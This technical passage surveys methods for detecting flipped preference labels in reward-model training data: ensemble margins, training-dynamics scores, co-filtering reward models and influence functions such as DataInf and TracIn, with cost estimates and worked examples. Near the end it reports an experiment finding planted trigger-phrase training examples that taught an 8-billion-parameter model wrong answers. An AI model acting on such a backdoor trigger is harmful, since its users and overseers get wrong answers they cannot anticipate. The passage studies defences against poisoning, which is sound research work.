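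Wang and colleagues checked the labels by having GPT-4 relabel their validation pairs, which the ten models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by mean margin and divided them into groups of 500.

| Group of 500 validation pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the original label |
|---|---|
| Lowest mean margins | 16.4% |
| Mean margins near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest mean margins | 95.6% |

If GPT-4 was right every time, about 84% of the labels in the lowest group were wrong. That group is only about 3% of the validation set, so the result applies to the most extreme pairs, not all pairs below zero. Some of the agreement between GPT-4 and the reward models may also come from shared preferences that careful human readers would reject.

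The researchers then divided the training data into ten equal groups by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups improved the models trained on them.

The paper also describes training on the full dataset with only the lowest 10% of labels reversed. The model's predicted probabilities settled near 0 and 1 after about 5,000 steps, compared with 10,000 steps for the original labels. Reversing these labels and softening them each reduced the harm from incorrect preferences, though the paper shows this with training curves and gives no accuracy figures.

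This is weaker evidence of correct detection than it may seem. The reversed labels all agree with the ensemble's ranking, so they teach a new model to rank pairs similarly. If the ensemble and the validation labels share a bias, reversing labels to match that bias can also raise measured accuracy. GPT-4's labels provide a more independent check. On the original validation labels, models trained without correction did best, peaking at around 4,500 steps before declining. On labels that GPT-4 supplied or confirmed, the corrected models were more stable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected models were fitting mistakes in the dataset.

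They did not compare the ten-model mean with a single model's margin, so we can't tell from their results how much the other nine models contributed. Later work gives an indirect hint. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Anthropic-HH and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs. A single model scored 66.5%, and an ensemble of two independently trained models scored 68.8%. This modest gain in reward-model accuracy may not carry over to finding flips.

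### Scores from the course of training

A loss trajectory gives repeated measurements from a single model. Three kinds of score summarize it.

**Early loss** is the pair's loss at a fixed early point, such as the end of the first epoch.

**Area Under the Margin (AUM)** is the average margin over all T epochs, (m₁ + … + m_T) / T. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for image classifiers, where the margin is the score of the labeled class minus the highest score of any other class. When there are only two responses to compare, this margin is the reward margin.

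*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) introduced **confidence** and **variability**. Confidence is the average probability that the model assigns to the recorded label across training epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Examples low in both are called "hard to learn". *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI* (2024) applies the method to Romanian sentence pairs. It describes low-confidence examples as likely to be mislabeled and treats high variability with middling confidence as a sign of ambiguity.

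All three scores rely on early learning, the tendency of a network to learn shared patterns before it memorizes exceptions. Pleiss and colleagues describe how a mislabeled example's own gradient pushes the network toward the wrong label, while the gradients of similar, correctly labeled examples push against it. The network often fits the wrong label eventually, but the example's training trajectory still shows the earlier conflict.

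The following invented pairs go through four epochs of training.

| Pair | Margin after each epoch | Early loss | Average margin | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | −1.4, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Close call | 0.0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Clean pair | 1.4, 2.0, 2.4, 2.7 | 0.22 | 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

By the end of training, the model has memorized the flipped pair so well that the pair's margin is higher than the close call's. A filter that uses only the final margin would therefore remove the close call first. The flipped pair still ranks as the most suspicious by both early loss and average margin.

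Confidence and variability are harder to interpret because the same wrong label can fall into different categories depending on how long the model trains. After two epochs, the flipped label has a confidence of 0.28 and a variability of 0.08, so it looks hard to learn. After four, its middling confidence and high variability make it look ambiguous.

Averaging also removes noise. Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of a clean and a mislabeled image during training. The two curves crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. AUM rankings from networks with different architectures had a rank correlation of 98%. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that confidence and variability were fairly stable when they retrained from different starting parameters. If preference data behave the same way, computing AUM with several models would barely change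 the ranking.

AUM still needs a threshold, and zero is a poor choice. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images had a negative AUM when 40% of labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues solved this by assigning some images to a fake extra class, which guaranteed that their labels were wrong, and setting the threshold from their AUMs. Preference pairs have no equivalent, because the only alternative to the recorded label is its reverse. A developer could reverse some labels and observe their scores, but this would correct some labels that were already wrong.

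### When early learning fails

Many developers train reward models for a single epoch, as Wang and colleagues did. Training then uses each pair once, so logging the loss gives one number per pair rather than a trajectory. If the loss is computed before the model trains on the pair, that number is a held-out measurement. But a pair in the first hundred steps is scored by a nearly untrained model, so its loss is not comparable with that of a pair near the end. PLC-DPO's running average and standard deviation partly correct for this.

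Saving several checkpoints and scoring the whole dataset with each one recovers the training-loss trajectory, but this may add little when training is short. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on training and validation pairs rose almost together during the first epoch and diverged only afterwards, which suggests that the model memorized little in that epoch. A margin taken at the end of the first epoch may then be nearly as informative as an average over checkpoints.

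High flip rates weaken the shared patterns that early learning depends on. This problem is worse for preference pairs than Pleiss and colleagues' image results suggest. When they gave images random wrong labels, AUM had precision and recall of at least 90% at high noise rates. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, however, the correct label is still about 13 times as common as any particular wrong one. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so at a 40% flip rate the correct label is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one.

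Systematic flips cause a different failure because they follow a rule shared by many pairs. The model learns this rule early, so the flipped pairs have low losses from early in training onward. Pleiss and colleagues tested something similar by giving each class's mislabeled images the same wrong label, so that a mislabeled bird, for example, was always labeled a dog. They removed the images that AUM flagged and trained a new classifier on the rest. The table shows the new classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes.

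| Wrong labels | All data | After AUM filtering | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, any class | 25.0% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| 20%, one fixed class | 23.7% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 40%, any class | 43.3% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| 40%, one fixed class | 43.7% | 41.3% | 10.8% |

At 20% noise, the filter works almost as well for both kinds of error. At 40%, it removes nearly all the damage from scattered errors but almost none from systematic ones. This is partly because the systematically mislabeled images had higher margins than the images in the fake class, which set the threshold. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that a threshold designed for this kind of noise might do better.

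### A loss threshold for preference labels

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used early learning to filter preference labels in simulated robot control. A scripted teacher compared two short sequences of a robot's movements and gave the wrong answer at a chosen rate. The filtering method is based on a lower bound for the loss of a flipped pair.

Suppose that the loss of every clean pair is at most ρ. The model must then give the correct ranking a probability of at least e^(−ρ). On a flipped pair, the recorded label is the opposite of the correct ranking, so its probability is at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and its loss is at least

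−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

If clean pairs have losses of at most 0.1, flipped pairs have losses of at least 2.35, and any threshold in between separates them perfectly. If the maximum clean loss ρ is instead 0.69, which corresponds to a margin of zero, the minimum flipped loss is also 0.69 and the gap disappears. The argument therefore holds only if every clean pair has a positive margin, and many pairs with responses of nearly equal quality don't. It also assumes the model ranks flipped pairs as accurately as clean ones, which is false for flips that the model has memorized or that follow a rule it has learned.

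Cheng and colleagues set ρ to the largest loss among the pairs that the filter classed as trusted at the last update. They then add a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses to make the filter more tolerant, and they shrink this allowance as training goes on. The model trains on pairs below the threshold. Pairs above a second, fixed threshold have their labels reversed, and those in between are left out of the update. Because early filtering mistakes can build up, they also pretrain the reward model before any preference labels arrive.

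### Two models that filter for each other

When a model uses its own loss to select its training data, it tends to keep the labels that match its current mistakes. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this with Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains two reward models. In each batch, each model selects the pairs with the lowest loss for the other to train on. At the start of each epoch, CRM also sorts the data from large margins to small ones, so that both models learn from easy pairs first.

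They trained 3-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH with 40% of the labels reversed at random and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.4% |
| One model, easy pairs first, no filtering | 71.5% |
| One model that filters by its own loss | 67.6% |
| Two models that filter for each other, no sorting | 72.3% |
| Full CRM | 74.4% |

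The single model that filtered its own data did worse than the one that kept all the pairs and only changed their order. Exchanging selections between two models helped because the models made partly different mistakes. Exchanging would probably not help with systematic flips, which would cause the same mistakes in both models, but these experiments tested only random flips.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well high loss identifies flipped pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, they flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Under CRM, 83% of the flagged pairs were flipped, compared with 78% under an ordinary reward model. Recall was also 83% and 78%, because the number of flagged pairs equaled the number of flipped pairs. CRM leaves many suspicious pairs out of its updates, so its models have less opportunity to memorize them, which may explain the gain.

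Both figures are surprisingly high, given that at this flip rate the ordinary reward model ranked only 60% of unaltered test pairs correctly on Anthropic-HH and 63% on UltraFeedback. If margins follow a bell curve, a model with 63% accuracy should reach only about 55% precision when it flags 40% of the data. The training pairs may have been easier than the test pairs, or the two measurements may come from different points in training. CRM's five-point advantage is therefore easier to interpret than either figure on its own.

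The same paper complicates Wang and colleagues' finding that near-zero pairs are merely uninformative. Zhang and colleagues sorted pairs by the mean and variance of their loss across epochs and trained reward models on subsets of each type. They used those reward models to train language models, and had GPT-4 compare the language models' answers with reference answers. On helpfulness prompts, the language model trained using the high-variance subset won 25% of comparisons and lost 47%, while the one trained using the high-loss subset won 20% and lost 30%. The high-variance subset included many pairs that people found hard to judge, but high-variance pairs can also include memorized flips, as in the four-epoch example above.

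### A stability test that is not a flip detector

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) measures how easily a pair's margin falls when the model changes slightly. Its method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), shifts the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that most reduces the average margin of the current batch. Pairs whose margins fall a lot get less weight in training. This measure describes the model at one moment, so it is not a loss trajectory, although the paper also tracks how it changes during training.

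Cho, Kim and Kim reversed 20% of labels at random and followed 2,000 pairs at five checkpoints across the first epoch. By the end, the average weight of the flipped pairs was 16.9% lower than that of the clean ones. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% were flips, so removing that fifth would delete about 120 of the 400 flips along with 280 clean pairs. If the scores are bell-shaped, this implies an AUROC of about 0.61, below the 0.69 and 0.73 for margin-based methods on random flips at the same rate. Cho, Kim and Kim warn against using the weight as a noise classifier, since most pairs are clean even in the lowest group.

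GAPO can still improve training without identifying individual flips, because it only has to reduce their combined effect. In a separate experiment on Anthropic-HH, it ranked 64.9% of test pairs correctly with 20% random flips, compared with 62.9% for DPO. When the flips favored shorter responses, accuracy fell to 58.3% for GAPO and 54.3% for DPO. The accuracy of Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, fell from 64.2% with random flips to 49.2% with length-based ones, below plain DPO.

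### The cost of each signal

Training on a pair takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, because the backward pass that computes the gradients takes about twice as much as the forward pass. The table lists how many forward passes each signal requires beyond those already included in training.

| Signal | Training runs | Extra forward passes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss or AUM, logged during training | 1 | 0 |
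| AUM with a fake class to set the threshold | About 1, made up of two half-length runs | 0 |
| Confidence and variability at k saved checkpoints | 1 | k |
| Mean and spread of M models | M | M |

Training ten models for one epoch each and scoring the whole dataset with every model takes about as much compute as 13 ordinary one-epoch runs. Scoring at checkpoints also adds compute. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) describes scoring a pool of 60,000 examples every half epoch, which adds 120,000 forward passes per epoch, or about two thirds of the compute used for training.

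The filters built into training fall between these extremes. Cheng and colleagues' threshold uses losses already computed during training. GAPO roughly doubles the time per training step. Zhang and colleagues report that CRM with two 3-billion-parameter models uses 2.6 times the baseline training computation, while a single 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.33 times. On unaltered labels, the pair of smaller models scored 77.2% on RewardBench and the larger model scored 73.0%. CRM also needs an estimate of the flip rate to decide how many pairs to discard, and Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data. That sample is a form of trusted data, though CRM uses it only to set the share of pairs to discard, not to rank them.

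## What an influence score computes and what it costs

An influence score estimates how the loss on a trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more during training. A developer could measure this directly by retraining the reward model with extra weight on that pair, but scoring 15,000 pairs this way would take 15,000 more training runs. Influence functions avoid this retraining by estimating the change from the model already trained.

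### From extra weight to trusted-set loss

The calculation uses gradients and a Hessian. A gradient lists, for each trainable parameter, the rate at which a loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is a square table of the rates at which each gradient entry changes as each parameter increases. It describes the curvature of the loss, which is high in directions where a small change in the parameters soon raises the loss and near zero in directions where even a large change barely affects it.

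Let θ stand for the parameters, L(θ) for the average training loss and ℓ_k(θ) for the loss of pair k. Giving pair k a small extra weight ε changes the training objective to

L(θ) + ε ℓ_k(θ)

If training reached a minimum of L, the gradient of L is zero there. The extra weight adds a gradient of ε g_k, where g_k is the gradient of pair k's loss, so the parameters have to move. Moving them by a small amount Δ changes the gradient of L by HΔ, where H is the Hessian of L. At the new minimum the two contributions cancel:

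HΔ + ε g_k = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_k

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts a push on the parameters into a movement, which is large in flat directions and small in steep ones. The trusted-set loss then changes by the dot product of its own gradient, g_V, with Δ. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

influence of pair k = −g_V · H⁻¹ g_k

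Min and colleagues apply this formula to reward models. A positive score means extra weight on the pair would raise the trusted-set loss, so the pair is harmful. Removing one of n pairs is equivalent to setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in trusted-set loss is −1/n times the score.

In an invented example, a reward model has two parameters, a weight on factual accuracy and a weight on length. The preferred responses in the trusted set are short and accurate. The gradient of the loss on this set is (−0.2, 0.4), so raising the accuracy weight lowers the loss and raising the length weight increases it. The curvature is 0.1 for the accuracy weight and 0.025 for the length weight, so a gradient of the same size moves the length weight four times as far.

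| Training pair | Gradient (accuracy, length) | Influence score | Score without H⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped; chosen response is longer and less accurate | (0.3, −0.6) | +10.2 | +0.30 |
| Clean; chosen response is shorter and more accurate | (−0.2, 0.1) | −2.0 | −0.08 |
| Clean; chosen response is longer and more accurate | (−0.3, −0.1) | +1.0 | −0.02 |

In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, removing the flipped pair would lower the trusted-set loss by about 0.001. An influence score measures how much a pair raises that loss, whether or not its label is correct. The third pair has a correct label but still gets a positive score, because it teaches the model to reward length as well as accuracy.

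Zero is a poor threshold for flagging pairs as flipped. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all the training pairs add up to zero, and so do their influence scores. Some pairs will therefore have positive scores even in a dataset with no flips, so a developer has to work down from the highest scores instead.

The sign also varies between papers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign, so a positive score marks a helpful example. The paper notes that this reverses the original formula of Koh and Liang, who brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. A developer using unfamiliar code can check the convention by scoring a training pair against itself. If positive means harmful, the score should be negative, because extra weight on a pair should lower its own loss.

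### Assumptions that a neural reward model breaks

The derivation assumes that training stopped at a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. Training only the last layer of a reward model nearly meets these assumptions, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in that layer's weights, but training deeper layers does not. Sindlinger and colleagues note that a neural network's loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, and that developers rarely train until the loss stops falling.

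Some of the flat directions come from the model's design. Changing a constant term in the last layer shifts every reward equally, so the margins and the loss stay the same. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the small add-on that Min and colleagues trained, stores each change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, so doubling one and halving the other has no effect on the model. The Hessian has no inverse if the loss has a flat direction.

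The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. In the example above, a λ of 0.01 lowers the third pair's score from +1.0 to +0.6. A λ of 1 makes the two curvatures almost equal, at 1.1 and 1.025, so the score becomes −0.02 and the Hessian no longer affects the ranking.

Damping also changes what the score estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for neural networks approximate the "proximal Bregman response function" rather than the effect of retraining. This function describes how the existing model adjusts to one example when penalties discourage it from changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. This approximation may still be good enough for ranking suspicious pairs, since finding flips does not require predicting exactly what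 retraining would do.

### Related scores built from the same gradients

Several cheaper scores use the same ingredients. The table writes them all so that a positive value is a reason for suspicion.

| Score | Formula | What it estimates | Needs a trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-set influence | −g_V · H⁻¹ g_k | Rise in trusted-set loss once the model has fully adjusted to extra weight on pair k | Yes |
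| Gradient similarity | −g_V · g_k | Rise in trusted-set loss after one small training step on pair k | Yes |
| TracIn | −(η₁ g_V,₁ · g_k,₁ + η₂ g_V,₂ · g_k,₂ + …) | Total rise in trusted-set loss from the training steps on pair k | Yes |
| Self-influence | g_k · H⁻¹ g_k | Fall in pair k's own loss when it gains weight | No |

Gradient similarity replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so it ignores curvature and needs no inversion. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) uses it as a baseline for its influence scores.

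TracIn computes gradient similarity at several training checkpoints, multiplies each value by that checkpoint's learning rate η, and adds up the results. This helps find flips that the model later memorizes. In the earlier four-epoch example, memorization cut the slope of the flipped pair's loss from 0.80 to 0.14. The final model's gradient therefore retains little evidence of the flip, but TracIn also includes the early gradients, much as an average margin includes the early margins.

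Self-influence is high when the model could not have fitted a pair without training on it. This is often true of flipped labels, because the rest of the data contradicts them. It is also true of correct labels on subjects the rest of the data rarely covers, a weakness self-influence shares with ensemble disagreement. Self-influence needs no trusted set, so it can be used to test whether gradients are useful without the extra information such a set provides.

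### Why two influence methods can disagree

When two methods rank the same pairs differently, a natural explanation is that at least one of them is a poor approximation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the methods may be estimating different quantities. They define influence by three choices:

- the behavior to measure, such as the loss on a trusted pair or its margin
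- the intervention, such as adding weight to a training pair or removing it
- the training process that follows, such as a single step, full adjustment to a new minimum, or retraining from scratch

If two methods differ in any of these choices, their rankings can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch. Approximation error is the gap between a method's estimate and the exact answer for the same three choices.

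To separate the two, they used logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. Their version has a single minimum, so they could compute exact answers. They varied one choice at a time. Full adjustment to a new minimum produced a ranking almost uncorrelated with the ranking from one training step, although five steps gave nearly the same ranking as one. Removing an example also gave a different ranking from giving it more weight. They then held all three choices fixed and compared approximate scores with exact ones. For loss-based scores, agreement was high for small changes and fell as the training step or the added weight grew.

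Gradient similarity estimates the effect of a single training step, so it is more than a crude version of influence. A disagreement between it and an influence score about a preference pair does not by itself show that either is inaccurate. Neither is the probability that the label is wrong, so researchers need to flip some labels deliberately to find out which is more useful for cleaning data.

The choice of behavior matters for reward models too. For a single trusted pair, the loss and the margin give equivalent rankings, but over a whole trusted set the rankings can differ. The loss is steeper at low margins, so a trusted pair with a margin of −1.5 counts about 17 times as much as one with a margin of 3. This emphasizes the model's mistakes, but it also gives extra weight to any wrong labels in the trusted set, since those tend to have negative margins.

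In image data with 20% wrong labels, Li and colleagues (2026) found that whether to use the trusted loss or the model's score for the correct class depends on the influence method. Switching from the loss to the score raised TracIn's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.72 but lowered the AUROC of LiSSA, an iterative way of estimating H⁻¹g, from 0.76 to 0.64. A weak result for one influence method may therefore be due to the quantity the researchers chose to measure.

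### DataInf with compressed gradients

The reward model used by Min and colleagues has 42 million trainable parameters, so its Hessian has about 1.8 quadrillion entries and would take up 7 petabytes at four bytes per entry. They start from DataInf, a method that never builds the matrix.

DataInf makes two simplifications. It first replaces the Hessian with an average over the training pairs of v vᵀ, the table of all products between entries of a pair's gradient v. It then inverts this table for each pair separately, with damping, and averages the inverses, although the correct order would be to average first and invert afterwards. The change of order saves a great deal of work because the inverse for a single pair has a simple formula:

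(v vᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [ I − v vᵀ / (λ + v · v) ]

Putting the average of these inverses into the influence formula gives

influence of pair k ≈ −(1/λ) [ g_V · g_k − average over i of (g_V · v_i)(v_i · g_k) / (λ + v_i · v_i) ]

Every quantity on the right-hand side is a dot product between two gradients. The first term is gradient similarity, and the second is a correction that gives less weight to directions in which many training gradients point.

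That correction removes some fraction of the first term in each direction, and over any set of perpendicular directions those fractions add up to less than one. DataInf can therefore discount at most one direction by more than half, whereas an exact damped inverse could do so for thousands. If DataInf runs separately on each layer, this limit applies to each layer. DataInf's ranking should stay close to that of gradient similarity unless a large share of the training gradients point the same way.

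Min and colleagues cite an upper bound on DataInf's error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer. They add that the bound describes the worst case and that nobody can measure the actual error on a large language model, because that would require the exact influence scores.

DataInf still needs the gradients, and 160 megabytes per pair is too much to store for a large dataset. Min and colleagues shrink each gradient with a method called one-permutation one-random-projection (OPORP):

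1. Shuffle the 42 million numbers into a random order.
2. Multiply each number by +1 or −1, chosen at random.
3. Divide the list into 65,536 bins of about 640 numbers and add up the numbers in each bin.

The compression applies the same shuffle and the same random signs to every gradient. The dot product of two compressed gradients therefore includes the product of each pair of corresponding entries unchanged, because both entries were multiplied by the same sign. It also includes products of unrelated entries that fell into the same bin, but these have random signs and mostly cancel out.

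Compression adds noise of about 1/√65,536, or 0.004, to the cosine of the angle between two gradients. This noise barely changes a cosine of 0.1, but it is twice as large as a cosine of 0.002. Pairs with extreme scores are therefore likely to keep their rank, while pairs with scores near zero may be reordered.

Min and colleagues compared compressed scores with ordinary DataInf scores on their two sets of planted flips.

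| Planted flips | AUROC, DataInf | AUROC, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Favoring length | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Favoring sycophancy | 0.715 | 0.711 |

Scores with and without compression had a correlation of 0.93 in the sycophancy experiment. For the length experiment, the paper's table lists both 0.94 and 0.54 for what should be a single correlation. The higher value fits the paper's description of the two methods as very similar. If 0.54 is correct, compression changed many scores without making detection worse, which can happen if the changes mostly affect pairs far from any useful threshold. Either way, the comparison shows only that compression does little harm to DataInf's ability to find these flips, not how close DataInf is to exact influence.

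### Conjugate gradients on adapter weights

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias keep more of the curvature. They train LoRA weights on a 1-billion-parameter model, which leaves about 1.2 million trainable parameters, and use roughly 8,500 pairs of short summaries. For a trusted pair with gradient g, they look for the list of numbers x that satisfies

(H + λI) x = g

with λ = 0.01. The solution equals the damped inverse Hessian times g, so the influence of training pair k is −x · g_k. They find x with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step:

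1. Start with x = 0. Set the residual r, the part of g not yet accounted for, to g, and set the search direction p to g as well.
2. Draw 20 training pairs and use them to compute h = Hp + λp. Backpropagating twice gives Hp without building H.
3. Set α = (r · r) / (p · h). Add αp to x and subtract αh from r.
4. Stop if r is close to zero. Otherwise, divide the new r · r by the old one to get β, set the new direction to r + βp, and go back to step 2.

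In the two-parameter example, with the exact Hessian and no damping, the method's first step gives x = (−5, 10) and the second gives (−2, 16), which is exactly H⁻¹g_V. Taking the dot product of this x with each of the three pair gradients and reversing the sign gives the table's scores of +10.2, −2.0 and +1.0. In exact arithmetic the method takes at most as many steps as there are parameters, and in practice developers stop it much sooner.

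That guarantee assumes H stays the same. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias draw a new batch of 20 pairs at every step, so H changes slightly each time and the steps may partly undo each other. They do not report how close their solutions are to the true ones.

Their procedure also does more work than it needs to. It solves the equation separately for each of 100 trusted pairs, recomputes every training pair's gradient for each solution, and then averages the 100 scores. Because the formula is linear in the trusted gradient, averaging the 100 gradients first and solving once would give the same average score with an exact solver. Separate solutions are useful only for finding which trusted pairs a given training pair harms.

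The trusted set in this experiment is a random sample of held-out pairs. Nobody checked its labels, so it probably contains flips at about the same rate as the training data. Random flips weaken the average trusted gradient, and a bias shared with the training labels can point it in the wrong direction.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that influence and gradient similarity overlapped strongly on the most harmful pairs, but little more than chance on the most helpful ones. Finding flipped labels depends on identifying the harmful pairs, so this overlap suggests that curvature may add little. In their retraining tests, however, removing pairs based on influence worked somewhat better than removing them based on gradient similarity, although the test set was too small to establish that the gain over training on all the data was real.

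### Running time and storage

For 100,000 preference pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, Min and colleagues report that computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating the scores then took 92.3 seconds. Plain DataInf takes 28.8 hours. It must backpropagate through the data at least twice, because the full gradients from the first pass are too large to keep. Compression shrinks them from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

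The 11.1 hours come to 0.4 seconds per pair. Once the training gradients are on disk, compressing the gradients of 1,000 new trusted pairs should take about seven minutes at the same rate, and scoring the whole training set takes another minute and a half. A developer could therefore check for length bias, sycophancy and other faults in turn without recomputing the training gradients.

Computing each pair's gradient once takes about as much arithmetic as one epoch of training, but it runs more slowly because the software must keep the pairs' gradients separate instead of adding them up across a batch. Min and colleagues trained their reward model for four epochs, so one gradient pass is a modest addition. Five-way cross-fitting of the same model would add about 12 epochs of computation, and training nine more models for an ensemble would add 36. Influence scores take more computation than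 a margin that training has already produced, but they can take less than a held-out margin or an ensemble.

TracIn needs a gradient for every pair at every checkpoint, so using five checkpoints takes five times as much computation as gradient similarity. With conjugate gradients, the amount of computation depends on the number of steps and the number of separate solutions. At 50 steps per solution and 20 pairs per batch, 100 solutions would require 100,000 Hessian calculations on individual pairs, about 12 for every pair in Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's training set.

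### Are the approximations reliable for language models?

The most negative evidence comes from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), an earlier paper by the group that proposed the specification framework. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether the training example with the strongest influence on a harmful answer was itself harmful. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples, DataInf was right 92.5% of the time on Llama 2. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, it was right 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, was right 97.7% of the time.

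This comparison is limited evidence about flipped labels, because harmful and harmless examples differ in their text, and a method that matches similar texts can easily tell them apart. Reversing a preference label leaves both responses unchanged, so a method that ignores which response the labeler chose cannot detect it. In the image experiment with wrong labels, Li and colleagues (2026) found that similarity between representations had an AUROC of only 0.53, below the influence methods in most of their configurations.

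The 2024 paper also found that methods with and without a Hessian often performed alike, which it attributes to damping. When most directions are nearly flat, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so influence is roughly gradient similarity. This holds in the flat directions, but the gradients of training examples lie mainly in the curved ones, where the Hessian can still matter. DataInf's limited correction could also explain its results.

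Another objection in the paper is that parameter changes are a poor guide to behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data broke the model's safety training. An influence score also depends on the direction of the movement, through the dot product with the trusted gradient, so equally large movements can have different scores.

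Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence more directly by training small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. For the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences answered correctly, they checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences at the top. For the largest grammar model, the share of relevant sentences among the top ten reached 86% for one construction but only 30% for another. For facts, it never exceeded 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly related to the question, so the low figures partly reflect a strict definition of relevance.

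Accounting for curvature helped in these tests. Of the three methods, K-FAC, which approximates each layer's Hessian by combining two much smaller matrices, did best on all four grammatical constructions, and gradient similarity consistently did worst. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and they caution that influence scores are sensitive to randomness in training.

They also scaled every gradient to the same length before comparing directions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* does the same to stop sentences with large gradients from dominating the results. This could be a mistake when looking for flipped labels, because a label that contradicts the model tends to have a large gradient, and scaling removes that evidence.

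An experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model suggests that some of the earlier failures came from measuring the wrong behavior. Li and colleagues (2026) planted training examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. They report average precision for finding those examples, and random selection scored 0.105.

| Method | Loss over the whole response | Model's score for the answer itself |
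|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 |

Averaging the loss over a long response dilutes the effect of the few words that matter. A reward model avoids this problem because its loss depends on a single margin. Using several checkpoints also made a large difference, which fits the idea that gradients shrink once a model has learned an example. Ranking examples by the length of their gradients, which is equivalent to ranking them by self-influence without the curvature, scored only 0.115, so gradients were of little use in this test without a trusted set to compare them with.

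None of these experiments compared a reward model's influence scores with the results of retraining it without individual pairs. Such a test would be hard to run, since the predicted effect of removing one pair is often smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical data. It would also miss the combined effect of systematic flips. If 984 labels all favor length, removing one leaves 983 with the same bias, so retraining would change the model very little even though the 984 together do harm it.

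## When influence and margin rank pairs differently

Influence scores and reward margins share some information because they come from the same trained model. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, simple algebra separates the shared information from the information that only the influence score contains.

### The model's error times the pair's opposition

Suppose the reward model scores each response as a weighted sum of features such as quality and length, with weights θ. Let f be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, so the margin is m = θ · f. Reversing the label changes the sign of both f and m.

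Zhao notes that training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The influence formula that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, worked out for logistic regression therefore carries over to preference pairs. The gradient of a pair's loss is

g = −σ(−m) f

where σ(−m) is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label, or in other words its error on the pair. The gradient of the trusted-set loss is the sum of the same expression over the trusted pairs. Multiplying that sum by the inverse Hessian and reversing the sign gives

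u = H⁻¹ [ σ(−m₁) f₁ + σ(−m₂) f₂ + … ]

with one term for each trusted pair. Substituting both into the general formula, −g_V · H⁻¹ g, gives

influence = −σ(−m) (u · f)

The vector u is the direction the weights would move if the trusted pairs counted for more in training. The product u · f is the rate at which that move would raise the training pair's margin, so a negative value means the pair opposes the trusted data. An influence score is the model's error on a pair multiplied by how strongly the pair opposes u. The error depends only on the margin, so any information beyond the margin has to come from the second factor.

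Koh and Liang tested what each factor in the influence score contributes, using a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the error factor, the score greatly overestimated the influence of many training images. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for recognizing a test 7, although many were harmful. This second mistake arose because pixel values are never negative. Feature differences between two responses can be positive or negative, so the same mistake need not occur with preference pairs.

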